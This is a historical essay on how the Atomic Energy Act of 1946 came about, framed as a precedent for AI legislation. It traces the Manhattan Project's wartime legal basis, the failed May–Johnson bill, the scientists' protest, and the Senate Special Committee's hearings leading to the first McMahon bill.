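# The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for controlling a dangerous technology by statute

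## Atomic energy under wartime executive authority, 1942 to August 1945

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the 1946 Act) transferred control of atomic energy in the United States from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (the Commission). It set up a government monopoly over the material used to make bombs, a system of licences, and a category of information that was secret without any official having to classify it. Congress debated the law for ten months, largely in public. Since 2023, people have used it as a model in arguments about legislation on artificial intelligence. For that purpose, it matters what a statute could do that a president's order could not, and how the long debate changed the law.

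| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August 1945 | The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and three days later another on Nagasaki |
| 3 October 1945 | Two members of Congress introduce the War Department's bill, the May–Johnson bill |
| Late October 1945 | The Senate sets up a Special Committee on Atomic Energy |
| 20 December 1945 | The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, introduces a rival, the McMahon bill |
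| 16 February 1946 | News breaks of a Soviet spy ring in Canada |
| 1 June 1946 | The Senate passes an amended McMahon bill by voice vote |
| 20 July 1946 | The House of Representatives passes its own version, 265 to 79 |
| 1 August 1946 | President Harry Truman signs the 1946 Act |
| 1 January 1947 | The Commission takes over from the Army |

Until August 1945, atomic energy was controlled by the Manhattan Project, the Army-run wartime programme that built the bomb. The president and executive agencies acted under authority they already had, and Congress passed no act on atomic energy during that time.

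### What there was to control

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238. Only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons. When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, giving off energy and usually two more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. This chain reaction can be controlled to produce heat for power, but it produces an explosion if left unchecked. *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010), reports that by March 1940 physicists at Columbia University and the University of Minnesota had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235 and not uranium-238.

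That finding shaped the whole project because the two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions and so cannot be separated chemically. Raising the share of uranium-235, which is called enrichment, requires an industrial-scale plant that uses the slight difference in weight between the isotopes.

Plutonium also works in a bomb. It forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, and can be extracted chemically because it is a different element from uranium. The Army built a pilot pile in Tennessee and full-sized ones at Hanford in Washington state. Jones (1985), in *Manhattan*, the Army's official history, records that until early 1944 the chemists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had too little plutonium to work effectively on purifying it, so they practised on uranium. Jones also mentions uranium-233, a possible bomb material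 made from thorium, which helps to explain why a law about bombs would cover thorium ore.

The 1946 Act later used the term "source material" for uranium, thorium and other raw materials, and "fissionable material" for plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else able to release a large amount of energy in a chain reaction.

Good ore was rare too. Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, in a letter Jones reprints, that the United States had only poor ores in moderate quantities, that Canada and the former Czechoslovakia had some good ore, and that the most important source was the Belgian Congo. The Tennessee site, the Clinton Engineer Works, covered 59,000 acres, and spending on all the production plants, their towns and the supporting university research had reached about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.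 A private company that wanted to make enough material for a bomb would have needed imported ore, a great deal of electricity and a site that would have been hard to hide. A government that controlled the ore and the plants could therefore hope to control the weapon.

The basic science of fission was never an American secret. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin just before Christmas 1938, and by late January 1939, as Gosling recounts, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr was telling American scientists about it at a conference in Washington. The Manhattan Project mostly had to hide how to build a bomb, including which separation methods worked, how to purify the metals, and how to make the bomb explode. Opinions differed about how long that could stay secret. Major General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb,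 according to a history on the Energy Department's OSTI site. The first successful Soviet test came in 1949.

### What the Army's authority rested on

In late 1941 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a civilian wartime agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush, took direct charge of the uranium work, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the physicist Henry Smyth's account, which the government released within days of Hiroshima. The Army joined in 1942 because, according to Atomic Archive, the need for security suggested one of the armed forces, and the Army's Corps of Engineers knew how to build big plants. On 17 June 1942 Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, sent Roosevelt a report that recommended, among other things, acquiring sites. Roosevelt, his vice president, Stimson's War Department and General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, approved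 the report without a vote in Congress.

The lawyers still needed statutory authority, and they relied on laws that Congress had passed for other purposes. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army unit that carried out the project, listed these laws in its own history. The general authority was Public Law 703 of 2 July 1940, which let the Secretary of War build and operate plants for the "development, manufacture and storage of military equipment". This was a sound basis for making a weapon but a weak one for peacetime atomic energy, since electric power, medical isotopes and basic research are not military equipment. The power to build government plants also did not include the power to stop others from building their own.

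The project's contracts depended on the First War Powers Act of December 1941, which allowed the president to free government departments from the usual rules on making and amending contracts. Roosevelt did so for the War Department in Executive Order 9001 later that month. The Under Secretary of War passed some of this authority to Groves with effect from 1 September 1942, and Groves passed some of it on to the district engineer, so that an officer well down the chain of command could commit the government quickly. Under the act, the contracting power and a power to move functions between agencies would expire six months after the war ended, or earlier if Congress or the president chose. A war ends in law by a formal act, so the six months did not begin with the Japanese surrender. Truman did not proclaim even the end of hostilities until 31 December 1946. The Army therefore had some time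 left to use the contracting power after the surrender, but it could not know how much.

The funding had a different weakness, because most members of Congress did not know what it was for. Patterson (1945), then Under Secretary of War, explained in a memorandum that the money came from appropriations for the Corps of Engineers and a budget line called "Expediting Production". When the War Department wanted more, it held secret sessions with the House subcommittee on military appropriations, mentioned the project "in a general way" and said that it made the large sums necessary. Patterson and Marshall both testified off the record. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Congress authorised $800 million in 1944 through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*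 relates, from Groves's later account, that leaders of both chambers told other members that such items were part of the war effort and should not be questioned.

Patterson wrote, however, that members of Congress had heard "a good deal" about the project from their constituents, which is unsurprising given how many of them it employed. The arrangement worked because members who heard rumours were willing, in wartime, not to ask. Hiroshima removed any reason for that restraint. Every further year of operation needed new money, and from August 1945 the War Department would have to ask for it openly, from members who now knew what the money was for and could attach conditions.

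Wartime powers let the government take land quickly. The Army usually bought from willing sellers, but the Manhattan District judged that too slow for Tennessee and went to court. On 6 October 1942 the government filed a petition to condemn 56,200 acres under wartime legislation that allowed it to take possession at once and settle the price later. The court granted immediate possession. The first families received requests to leave on 15 November, about six weeks before Roosevelt formally authorised the Manhattan Project on 28 December. An owner could immediately draw between 85 and 90 per cent of the government's valuation, depending on the state of the title, and still contest the amount. Some owners won more. In the first case to reach trial, in May 1943, the jury awarded $22,000 for land that the War Department had valued at $15,000.

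Those disputes led Congress to examine how the Army had acquired land for the secret project. On 11 August 1943 a subcommittee of the House Military Affairs Committee began hearing landowners who said the Army had coerced and underpaid them. The subcommittee sent the War Department ten recommendations on how to value land and also gave them to the newspapers.

The end of the war would not affect the government's ownership of land to which it had taken full title. But the Army had only leases on 24 of the outlying plots it wanted for security, and the Manhattan District had leased two county bridges over the Clinch River for the war and six months after it. The power to take more land quickly was also temporary. It came from the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, which was due to expire at the end of 1944 until Congress extended it to the end of 1945. In August 1945 it had less than five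 months left unless Congress extended it again.

### Secrecy without a secrecy statute

No law in 1945 dealt specifically with atomic information. The closest was the Espionage Act of 1917, which made it a crime to obtain or pass on information about the national defence with intent, or reason to believe, that it would harm the United States or help a foreign country. The Act would remain in force after the war, although the death penalty it allowed for passing such information to a foreign government applied only in wartime. It was difficult to use as a means of control because a prosecutor had to prove that intent or reason to believe. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941) the Supreme Court gave "national defense" a broad meaning, but it relied on the intent requirement and noted that information the government had itself published would hardly support a conviction. A university physicist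 who worked out something important about uranium and sent it to a journal would therefore be much harder to convict than a spy. Each official release, beginning with Smyth's book, also made it harder to say what was still secret.

The project therefore maintained secrecy day to day mostly through contracts and conditions of employment. Companies and employees accepted security terms in order to work on it. According to a history of Army counterintelligence on the Federation of American Scientists site, Colonel James Marshall, the first district engineer, set up a Protective Security Section soon after taking the job in June 1942, with responsibility for personnel, plants and military information. The project also compartmentalised information, so that each person knew little beyond what the job required. Information still leaked, and the declassified official history counts more than 1,500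 investigations into unauthorised disclosures, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014).

Army contracts bound only the people who signed them. During the war, that included nearly everyone whose work mattered, because the Army paid for almost all the uranium research in the country. Once scientists began returning to their universities, the Army would still have some control over what they had learned in its service, but little or none over what they or their students discovered later.

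Without new legislation, the government would still own its plants after the surrender, and the Espionage Act would still be in force. But the special contracting powers would expire, Congress would debate the funding every year, and no law would prevent a private citizen from mining uranium, building a reactor or publishing the results.

### How a bill becomes law

Only Congress could fill that gap, and the fight that followed depended on its procedure. A member introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, and the presiding officer refers it to a committee. Most bills get no further than the committee, and the choice of committee can decide a great deal. In 1945 no committee was responsible for atomic energy, so a bill about it might go to the committee that dealt with the Army, or the chamber might create a special one. The chairman then decides whether to hold hearings, how long they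 last and which witnesses to call.

If the committee supports the bill, it can amend it, or even replace the whole text and keep only the number, before sending it to the full chamber, where members may amend it again and vote. The Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent, so a single senator can delay it. The other chamber then goes through the same process. If the two pass different texts, a conference committee with members from both negotiates a common one, which each chamber must accept before it goes to the president to sign or veto. Any bill unfinished when a Congress ends lapses and has to start again. The Congress sitting in August 1945 would end in the first days of January 1947.

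### Planning for a statute in secret

Some of the project's leaders had foreseen the gap. In 1944 Arthur Compton, who headed the project's work in Chicago, commissioned a study of atomic energy after the war, and the project's governing board commissioned another from the physicist Richard Tolman. Both studies recommended a broad programme with government support. In July 1944, a year before the first test explosion, Bush, Conant and their colleague Irvin Stewart wrote a proposal for domestic legislation. Conant gave it to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, in September, but no one began drafting a bill until the summer of 1945.

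Stimson created the Interim Committee in May 1945 with Truman's approval. It was called "interim" because it was to last only until a permanent body replaced it. Historians remember it chiefly for recommending, on 1 June, that the United States use the bomb against Japan without warning. Its official charge, which the Nuclear Museum quotes, also covered "post war research, development and controls" and the legislation to bring them about. Stimson chaired the committee. The other members were Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, officials from the State and Navy Departments, Truman's personal representative James Byrnes, and Stimson's assistant George Harrison, an insurance executive. No member was then serving in Congress, though Byrnes had been a senator.

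In June the committee asked Harrison to have a bill prepared. He gave the job to two War Department lawyers, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, who started from the Bush–Conant proposal and modelled their commission on the Manhattan Project. Four of the eight members met to review the draft on 19 July, three days after the first test, and the notes of the Interim Committee (1945) record disagreements on several issues that Congress would later fight over. Bush and Conant wanted an all-civilian commission, but Royall wanted strong military representation, partly because the subject was mainly military and partly because he thought Congress would act faster on a bill that reflected this. Conant worried about the "sweeping powers" over university research, and Compton suggested measuring experiments by the energy they released, so that small ones could stay free of control.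 Bush thought the censorship provisions were too broad and wanted the law to permit any publication that did not endanger national security.

The members agreed in principle on some of these points, including that the bill should lean towards freedom of research in universities as far as security allowed. They then gave the redrafting to two Army lieutenants, and Bush and Groves agreed to send longer written comments. The United States bombed Hiroshima eighteen days later. According to Atomic Archive, the revised draft reached Truman through the State Department shortly after the armistice.

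## The May–Johnson bill and the attempt to pass it quickly, autumn 1945

The draft that reached Truman in August 1945 would have put atomic energy under nine part-time commissioners and an administrator who would run the programme. The War Department wanted Congress to pass it quickly. By the end of the year Truman had stopped supporting the bill, and neither chamber ever passed it.

### What the bill contained

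Royall and Marbury had reserved four of the nine seats for officers, two from the Army and two from the Navy. Bush and Conant had opposed this in the Interim Committee in July, and Groves had suggested a compromise in which some commissioners would have military experience but not represent the services. Harrison thought the armed forces would probably have enough protection without reserved seats. The draft already gave them a Military Board, and he wanted to add a clause letting the president hand the whole field to the military in war or a threatened emergency.

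The members agreed more easily about pay, although their decision caused trouble later. Commissioners would receive a daily allowance but no salary, which the committee thought would make the posts less open to political pressure. The administrator would earn about $15,000 a year and a deputy about $12,000. Groves also asked that the administrator work under general rules, without seeking the commission's approval for each decision. Nine commissioners with other jobs could set policy, but they would have struggled to supervise an administrator who ran plants, laboratories and whole towns every day.

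Other parts of the plan also limited outside scrutiny. The General Accounting Office would audit the commission's spending for Congress, but the commission could exempt some payments from detailed accounting by certifying that the national interest required them. It could also impose secrecy orders on patents. Bush wanted scientists, technicians and lawyers exempt from civil service rules, and he asked for a clause saying that the commission would normally leave basic research to the universities.

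On 3 October Andrew May of Kentucky, chairman of the House Military Affairs Committee, introduced the bill as H.R. 4280. Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced it in the Senate as S. 1463. The bill kept the part-time commission of nine. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent but could remove them only on limited grounds. The commission, not the president, would choose the full-time administrator and deputy. Serving military officers could sit on the commission. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the two full-time posts were meant for civilians, but officers could hold them in certain circumstances.

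The commission would take over the Army's plants and stocks. It could buy or condemn ore and land, and it would control research as well as production. According to Gosling, the penalties for breaking its security regulations were ten years in prison and a fine of $100,000. The bill would make it a crime to break rules that the commission wrote and could change, whereas the offence in the Espionage Act depended on what the person intended or had reason to believe.

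### Truman's message of 3 October

On the day May and Johnson introduced the bill, Truman sent Congress a special message on atomic energy, saying that "we cannot postpone decisions in this field" (Truman Library, 1945). He had heard that many of the people who ran the plants and did the research were preparing to leave, often because they did not know what national policy would be. The country also needed to direct future research, control the raw materials, and guard against misuse by "ignorant or evil hands". He planned to open talks on international control with Britain and Canada, but he wanted the domestic law promptly, whatever happened in those talks.

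Truman asked for broad powers for the commission. It would be unlawful to produce, use, import or export the materials from which atomic energy comes except under conditions that the commission set. The Interim Committee had agreed in July that the commission needed no power over imports and exports, so the president's request went further on this point. Truman also wanted the commission to be able to buy property abroad, license its own property for research and development, and issue security regulations backed by penalties. He acknowledged that these measures "may seem drastic and far reaching".

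He also asked that the commission interfere as little as possible with private research and enterprise, and that it use existing institutions wherever it could. He wanted licences to make peacetime products widely available, on terms that prevented monopoly.

Truman's message in effect endorsed the May–Johnson bill, and historians usually describe it that way, but it did not name any bill. He asked for commissioners whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm, and he wrote nothing about part-time service, an administrator, officers in civilian posts or limits on removal. Those features of the bill soon came under attack, and he could later abandon them without contradicting his message. He was also vague about the message's scope. According to the Truman Library's *President's News Conference*, he told reporters that the first part dealt with peacetime control and that he would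 take up wartime use later, although he had also asked Congress to authorise research for military purposes.

Accounts conflict on how carefully the rest of the government had examined the bill. Departments normally cleared draft legislation with the president's Bureau of the Budget before sending it to Congress. For example, the Congressional Record (1945) for 3 October prints two Interior Department letters, about a lawyer's salary and shore land in Alaska, which both note that the bureau had no objection. Gosling writes that the affected agencies had approved the atomic energy draft before Truman backed it, but the National WWII Museum says that neither the bureau nor any other agency had. Some departments may well have seen the draft without the bureau clearing it. The bureau's director, Harold Smith, soon objected to the bill inside the White House, which suggests that his staff had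 not cleared it.

### Vandenberg's objection and the hearing of 9 October

The bill ran into trouble in the Senate on its first day. Senators introduced twelve other bills and a joint resolution on 3 October, and all of them went straight to committees. For Johnson's bill, the Congressional Record notes only that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", so no committee could start work on it.

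The obstacle was Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, who did not want Johnson's bill to go to the Military Affairs Committee. The Evening Post's short report *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945) records that he had already moved in early September to create a joint committee of six senators and six representatives to investigate the development and control of the bomb. At about the same time, McMahon introduced his own bill to put atomic energy under federal control and ban private exploitation. Johnson's bill was the War Department's, and if it had gone to Military Affairs, senators used to working with the department would have decided how long to examine it. The committee's chairman, Elbert Thomas of Utah, was in Paris at a labour conference.

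Vandenberg did not get his joint committee, but the delay gave the Senate time to set up the Special Committee instead. It agreed to do so on 22 October, and the members named in the Congressional Record included McMahon, Vandenberg and Johnson.

May had more control in the House because he chaired the committee that received the bill. He held a hearing on 9 October, six days after introducing it, and planned to close the record afterward. The four witnesses were Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War, Groves, Bush and Conant, and all of them supported the bill. If the committee had then sent it to the full House, the hearing record available to members would have contained no opposing testimony.

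Groves, Bush and Conant made a serious case that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy and that the commission needed sweeping powers to exercise it. No one in October 1945 could predict which discoveries would matter in five years, so a narrow statute might soon be useless. Patterson pointed out that the War Department was offering to give up its authority because atomic energy now raised more than military questions.

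Groves thought that more eminent people would serve on the commission if it was part-time, a view he repeated when he opposed McMahon's bill the following year, as Gosling recounts. Bush and Conant had worked that way during the war, when Conant advised the government while remaining president of Harvard. A commissioner who did not live on the salary, and whom a president could not easily dismiss, would be freer to give unwelcome advice. The bill's supporters saw its distance from politics as one of its chief merits.

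Bush and Conant were nevertheless defending a bill whose controls on research and publication had worried them in July. The committee had agreed that month that the bill should require the commission to set a quantitative limit below which universities could experiment freely, and this may have satisfied Conant. Both men had also been waiting for a law since the summer of 1944 and may have preferred a flawed one to another year of delay.

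### The scientists' protest

The first objections, which grew into a national campaign, came mainly from the laboratories, especially the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Many scientists there had not known what was in the bill until May and Johnson introduced it. Time's *The Atomic Age* described them rushing "from their laboratories into the political fray", writing to Congress and complaining to newspapers. Some talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown.

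Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had helped persuade Einstein to write to Roosevelt in 1939, was among the first to organise opposition in Washington. Harold Urey of Columbia University, who had discovered heavy hydrogen, called the bill totalitarian. Time reported that Urey also favoured a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons, which helps to explain the strength of his reaction. Anyone who hoped for an international agreement had reason to fear that passing a severe American secrecy law before the talks began would make other governments suspicious.

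The scientists objected most to the combination of secrecy and control over research. They had tolerated compartmentalisation during the war as a temporary measure. Under the bill, a peacetime commission could impose similar rules, enforced by prison terms, and a physicist might not know in advance which results they covered. A young researcher could avoid the risk by choosing another field. Truman himself had told Congress that the essential theory was already widely known and that foreign research could catch up with American work in time. If he was right, secrecy about basic science would protect little and might slow American research.

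The bill's defenders could answer that the commission would use its powers lightly, as Truman's message asked. The two sides disagreed most about whether to rely on that restraint. Supporters expected sensible people to run the commission and wanted them to have room to act. Opponents wanted the limits written into the statute, because later commissioners might be less sensible and the president would have trouble removing them.

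The scientists were divided over the bill. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence accepted it and urged Congress to pass it promptly. Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos, Fermi had led the building of the first pile, and Lawrence's laboratory had developed one of the methods for separating uranium. According to Gosling, Oppenheimer had some misgivings. He defended the bill partly because he trusted the people behind it. Bush, Conant and Stimson had thought about the problem longer than almost anyone, and he treated their approval as itself a reason to support the bill. The laboratories were also losing people, and a commission with broad powers could at least give those who stayed money and a purpose.

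Their support angered many younger colleagues. Herbert Anderson, a Chicago physicist who had worked with Fermi since 1939, wrote to a colleague at Los Alamos that the senior men had been duped and had probably never had a chance to study the bill. Truman had urged speed, arguing that uncertainty was driving scientists away. But many of the scientists he wanted to keep disliked the bill more than the delay, so passing it quickly might also have driven some of them out of the programme.

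May gave way and reopened the hearing for one more day, on 18 October. Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill, and Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton spoke for it. The printed record of the two days, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1945), runs to 141 pages, and the government sold it for 25 cents.

### How the bill lost its support

The extra hearing did not satisfy the critics. Time reported that the committee's members, "flooded with scientists' protests", had begun to overhaul the bill. They produced a revised version under a new number, H.R. 4566. The catalogue entry for the committee's report, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945), lists additional minority views, so the members did not agree even on the revision. The bill left May's committee only in this revised form, and the full House never voted on it, although the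 National WWII Museum states that the original bill "sailed through the House".

By then the bill also had opponents within the administration, who were more concerned about the president's authority than about the laboratories. Smith at the Bureau of the Budget and lawyers at the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, which managed the return to a peacetime economy, objected that the president would have little control over an agency that might affect war, diplomacy and the whole economy. He could not readily dismiss its members and would not choose its administrator, but voters who disliked its decisions would still hold him responsible.

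This objection concerned the commission's independence from political pressure, the feature that Bush and Conant valued most. That independence would also make the commission hard for an elected president to direct. The designers had worried mainly about political interference in a technical programme, while Truman's advisers were thinking about who would be accountable for the bomb.

Truman withdrew his support for the May–Johnson bill late in 1945, as it lost backing. He could do so without disowning his October message, which had pressed Congress to act at once. In a letter to McMahon on 1 February 1946 (Truman Library, 1946), he recalled that message while giving his views on McMahon's bill. He also praised the Senate hearings as "thorough and impartial" and thought they had helped the public understand what the legislation had to deal with.

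### Whether it was a "military bill"

Opponents called the May–Johnson bill a plan for military control, and many later accounts repeat that description. A history column from Y-12, one of the wartime plants at Oak Ridge, presents the bill's failure as part of a debate over whether to keep atomic energy under military control or transfer it to civilians. The National WWII Museum says the bill would have provided more civilian control, but also reports the worry that some provisions were "backdoors" for the military.

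The label had some basis. War Department lawyers and Army lieutenants had drafted the bill. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the Army both helped draft the bill and endorsed it. The bill's sponsors sat on the committees that dealt with the Army, and Groves was one of its main witnesses.

But the bill would have ended the Army's control of the plants, and the president would have appointed the commission's members. Even the July draft gave military officers only four of the nine seats. Much of the plan came from two civilians, Bush and Conant.

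The bill could have led to military dominance of atomic energy, most likely through the administrator's post. The part-time commissioners would have depended on the administrator both for information and to carry out their decisions. The bill allowed, but did not require, them to choose a serving officer. Groves was an obvious candidate, and if chosen, he might have gone on running atomic energy, as he had for the Army, under a civilian board. The scientists, who had spent three years under his security rules, saw this as a real danger.

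For many of the scientists, "military" also described an attitude. *Time* reported that they took the bill's emphasis on secrecy as a sign that the Army saw the atom mainly as a weapon, while they saw it as a frontier of knowledge. *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), Alice Kimball Smith's history of the scientists' movement, chronicles this side of the dispute. Civilian commissioners could have held the same attitude, and replacing the officers would not by itself have changed the rules on publication.

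The official account, Hewlett and Anderson's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1962), divides the story differently. For the autumn of 1945, its chapter outline lists "Army pressure for legislation" and then the rise of the scientists' opposition. It uses the phrase "civilian control" for the fight of early 1946, when Vandenberg proposed an amendment on the military's role. In this version, the Army matters in October chiefly as the sponsor of a hurried bill, and the contest over its formal place in the new agency comes later.

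The lawyer Byron Miller was closer to events, and *A Law Is Passed* (Miller, 1948) discusses legislation he had worked on. AIP's catalogue of his files, *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946*, lists drafts, memoranda and correspondence on the Act and includes the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion among its subjects. He had served in that office with James Newman, who later advised McMahon. Miller was therefore well placed to see why Truman's advisers turned against the bill, but he is hardly a neutral witness to the War Department's motives.

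The label "military control" fits some of the objections much better than others. If Congress had barred officers from every post, that would have answered the fear that Groves or someone like him would stay in charge. But the commission would still have controlled research and written secrecy rules with prison terms attached, so most of what Szilard and Anderson disliked would have remained. The limits on removal that troubled Smith would also have remained, since a president would have had just as much difficulty dismissing nine civilians.

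## The Senate hearings and the first McMahon bill, October 1945 to February 1946

May's committee had started with a finished bill and given its critics one day to testify. The Senate instead set up the Special Committee to study atomic energy first. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, introduced his alternative to the May–Johnson bill after more than three weeks of open hearings.

### The Special Committee

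On 22 October 1945 the Senate adopted Resolution 179, which created the Special Committee on Atomic Energy. The American Institute of Physics' catalogue entry for the committee's papers, *U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy records, 1945-1946*, gives its mandate as a "full, complete, and continuing study and investigation" of the development, use and control of atomic energy. Bills on the subject would now go to this committee instead of the Senate Military Affairs Committee. In the House, May's committee kept its jurisdiction.

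McMahon had proposed the new committee, so by Senate custom he could expect to chair it. He was 42, a lawyer who had once headed the Justice Department's criminal division, and he knew little about atomic energy. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes that he was a freshman; he had taken his seat only that January and would normally have waited years for a chairmanship. As chairman, he could choose the staff and witnesses and set the pace of the committee's work.

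McMahon chaired the special committee but did not have the votes to control it. The other Democrats were Johnson, whose name was on the War Department's bill, and four senators with far more seniority: Richard Russell of Georgia, Tom Connally of Texas, Harry Byrd of Virginia and Millard Tydings of Maryland. The Republicans were Vandenberg, Warren Austin of Vermont, Eugene Millikin of Colorado, Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa and Thomas Hart of Connecticut, a retired admiral. Taking the subject away from Military Affairs changed who ran the inquiry and how long it lasted, but few of these senators had any quarrel with the armed forces.

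### How the senators learned the subject

McMahon hired two advisers who sat with the senators at the hearings. Edward Condon, the scientific adviser, was a physicist and the new director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, Drueding's 2004 thesis on the scientists' movement, notes that Condon had briefly been assistant director of Los Alamos in 1943. He had left after a quarrel over Groves's security rules. James R. Newman, the special assistant, was a lawyer who also wrote about mathematics. He handled the legal work.

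War Department officials had reason to think that the committee's experts, Condon and Newman, were against them. The National WWII Museum counts Condon among the scientists who had called May's one-day hearing a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", and Newman came from the office whose lawyers had helped turn Truman against the May–Johnson bill.

According to the museum, the members spent most of November and December learning about physics and the possible uses of atomic energy from Condon and other scientists. They also travelled to Tennessee, and Groves later reminded them of the houses they had seen there and a laboratory they had visited one afternoon. Because the lessons and the trip came before or during the public testimony, the senators could ask better questions than May's committee could in October.

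Open hearings began on 27 November, and the first witness was Alexander Sachs, the economist who had carried Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939. Bush, Oppenheimer and Szilard testified in December, so the committee heard both defenders and critics of the May–Johnson bill. On 6 December it called Philip Morrison, a Los Alamos physicist who had inspected Hiroshima after the bombing. Only six senators attended that day, along with Representative John Murdock. The committee's first printed volume of hearings runs to 3 December, and the second covers 5 to 20 December.

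Ten of the Special Committee's eleven members heard Groves testify on 28 November. According to the committee's printed hearings (1945), many of their questions concerned the size of what the government now owned. Groves told them that the project and its contractors had directly employed 120,000 people at the peak, and that the total might have reached 225,000 with suppliers. Vandenberg observed that "we have some Federal cities on our hands" and asked him to describe them. Oak Ridge had held as many as 78,000 people, and the government owned everything in it, including the shops. Los Alamos had too little family housing to keep its staff in peacetime.

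Vandenberg also asked how long it would take to build a bomb from nothing, given what Groves now knew. Groves answered that it would take about two years if he had complete authority and "freedom from interference by suggestions from lots of people". With interference, he said, it might take five to ten years, because someone would always propose a better process. His answer was useful evidence about how the project had worked, and also an argument for the kind of powerful administrator that the May–Johnson bill would have created.

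Groves was unreliable about radiation. When Austin asked whether any radioactivity remained in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Groves gave him "a very positive 'none'". He told Millikin that, according to doctors, death from radiation was "a very pleasant way to die". In fact, many people had died of radiation sickness in the weeks after the bombings, often in great pain. McMahon did not know enough to contradict Groves, but asked why the War Department kept insisting that radiation had done so little harm. The exchange shows why it mattered that the committee could call people who did not work for Groves.

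Groves also testified, Time reported that week, that he wanted the United States to keep making bombs, at about $500 million a year, until there was a workable international policy. Such a policy would need inspectors who could go "into every man's house" anywhere in the world. Urey, who followed him, disagreed.

Groves would not discuss some things in public. When Millikin asked how much heat the explosion generated, Groves replied that he would "prefer not to answer that in open hearings". He could have answered in a closed session. The Army and McMahon also disagreed about how much secret information the committee should receive, and Hewlett and Anderson list an "Army-McMahon dispute" among the events of that autumn. The senators had to decide how the law should protect secret information without a full account of it.

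### S. 1717 as introduced

McMahon introduced S. 1717 on 20 December, the last day of the first round of hearings. (The National WWII Museum places the bill in early January, but AIP and Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* both give the December date.)

The first McMahon bill would have created a commission of five full-time civilians, in place of the nine part-time members proposed in the May–Johnson bill. The government would own all fissionable material and be its only producer. The commission would also make and store atomic weapons, so the Army would lose the bombs as well as the plants.

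The two bills differed most over science. The May–Johnson bill had put research under control, while S. 1717 presumed that research should be free. Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* quotes the statement of purpose in S. 1717, which called for the "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and for "maximum liberality" with related technical information. Section 9, titled "Dissemination of Information", opened by providing that basic scientific information in the fields of research the bill listed "may be freely disseminated". Congress later replaced that section with a much stricter one.

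The bill made basic science free but used a weaker phrase for technical information, which implied that the commission could hold some of it back. A paper on the structure of the nucleus was clearly basic science and the design of a separation plant was clearly technical information, but plenty of work fell between them. How readily plutonium splits is a fact of nature that a university physicist might measure out of curiosity, but a bomb designer needs the same figure. Someone would have to decide such cases, and under S. 1717 a scientist could at least argue from a statute that favoured publication.

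*The President and the Bomb* says the first version of the bill represented the views of the Manhattan Project scientists. It did represent the views of the many who had protested in October, but some of the best-known physicists had not joined them.

### Who drafted it

The Senate deliberately gave atomic energy to a committee other than Military Affairs, and McMahon introduced S. 1717 as that committee's chairman. Accounts that credit the Military Affairs Committee with writing the bill are therefore almost certainly wrong. The mistake may come from a bill for a national science foundation, which a Military Affairs subcommittee was working on at the same time. Some of the same lawyers followed both bills.

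The better evidence points to Newman and his former colleague Byron Miller. Newman was on McMahon's staff during the hearings. AIP lists drafts on both atomic energy and the science foundation among Miller's papers, which suggests that Miller had a hand in the text. *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, an Atomic Insights blog post that draws on Miller's 1948 history, calls him one of the people most responsible for writing the law and getting it passed.

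According to the Nuclear Museum, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago enlisted Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Levi argued that the government should not back a bill that amounted to a judgment about how research "can be best carried out". The museum, like most short accounts, attributes the McMahon bill to McMahon himself. He sponsored it and was politically responsible for it, but he probably wrote little of the text.

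S. 1717 came largely from lawyers who had served in the administration. Its full-time commission addressed part of their former office's objection to the May–Johnson bill, regardless of what scientists at the laboratories thought of such a commission. The scientists' influence is easier to see in the provisions on research and publication.

### Objections from the War and Navy Departments

Hearings on the bill itself began in January, while the committee continued its general inquiry with a separate hearing on 24 January.

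Groves opposed S. 1717, although he had asked for something fairly close to it in November. He had recommended a commission independent of every existing agency, including the Army, "in complete control of policy" and subject only to Congress and the president. He wanted soldiers who knew the project to stay for as long as they were useful. According to Atomic Archive, he objected to the bill's weak security provisions, the military's small role, and the requirement that commissioners serve full-time.

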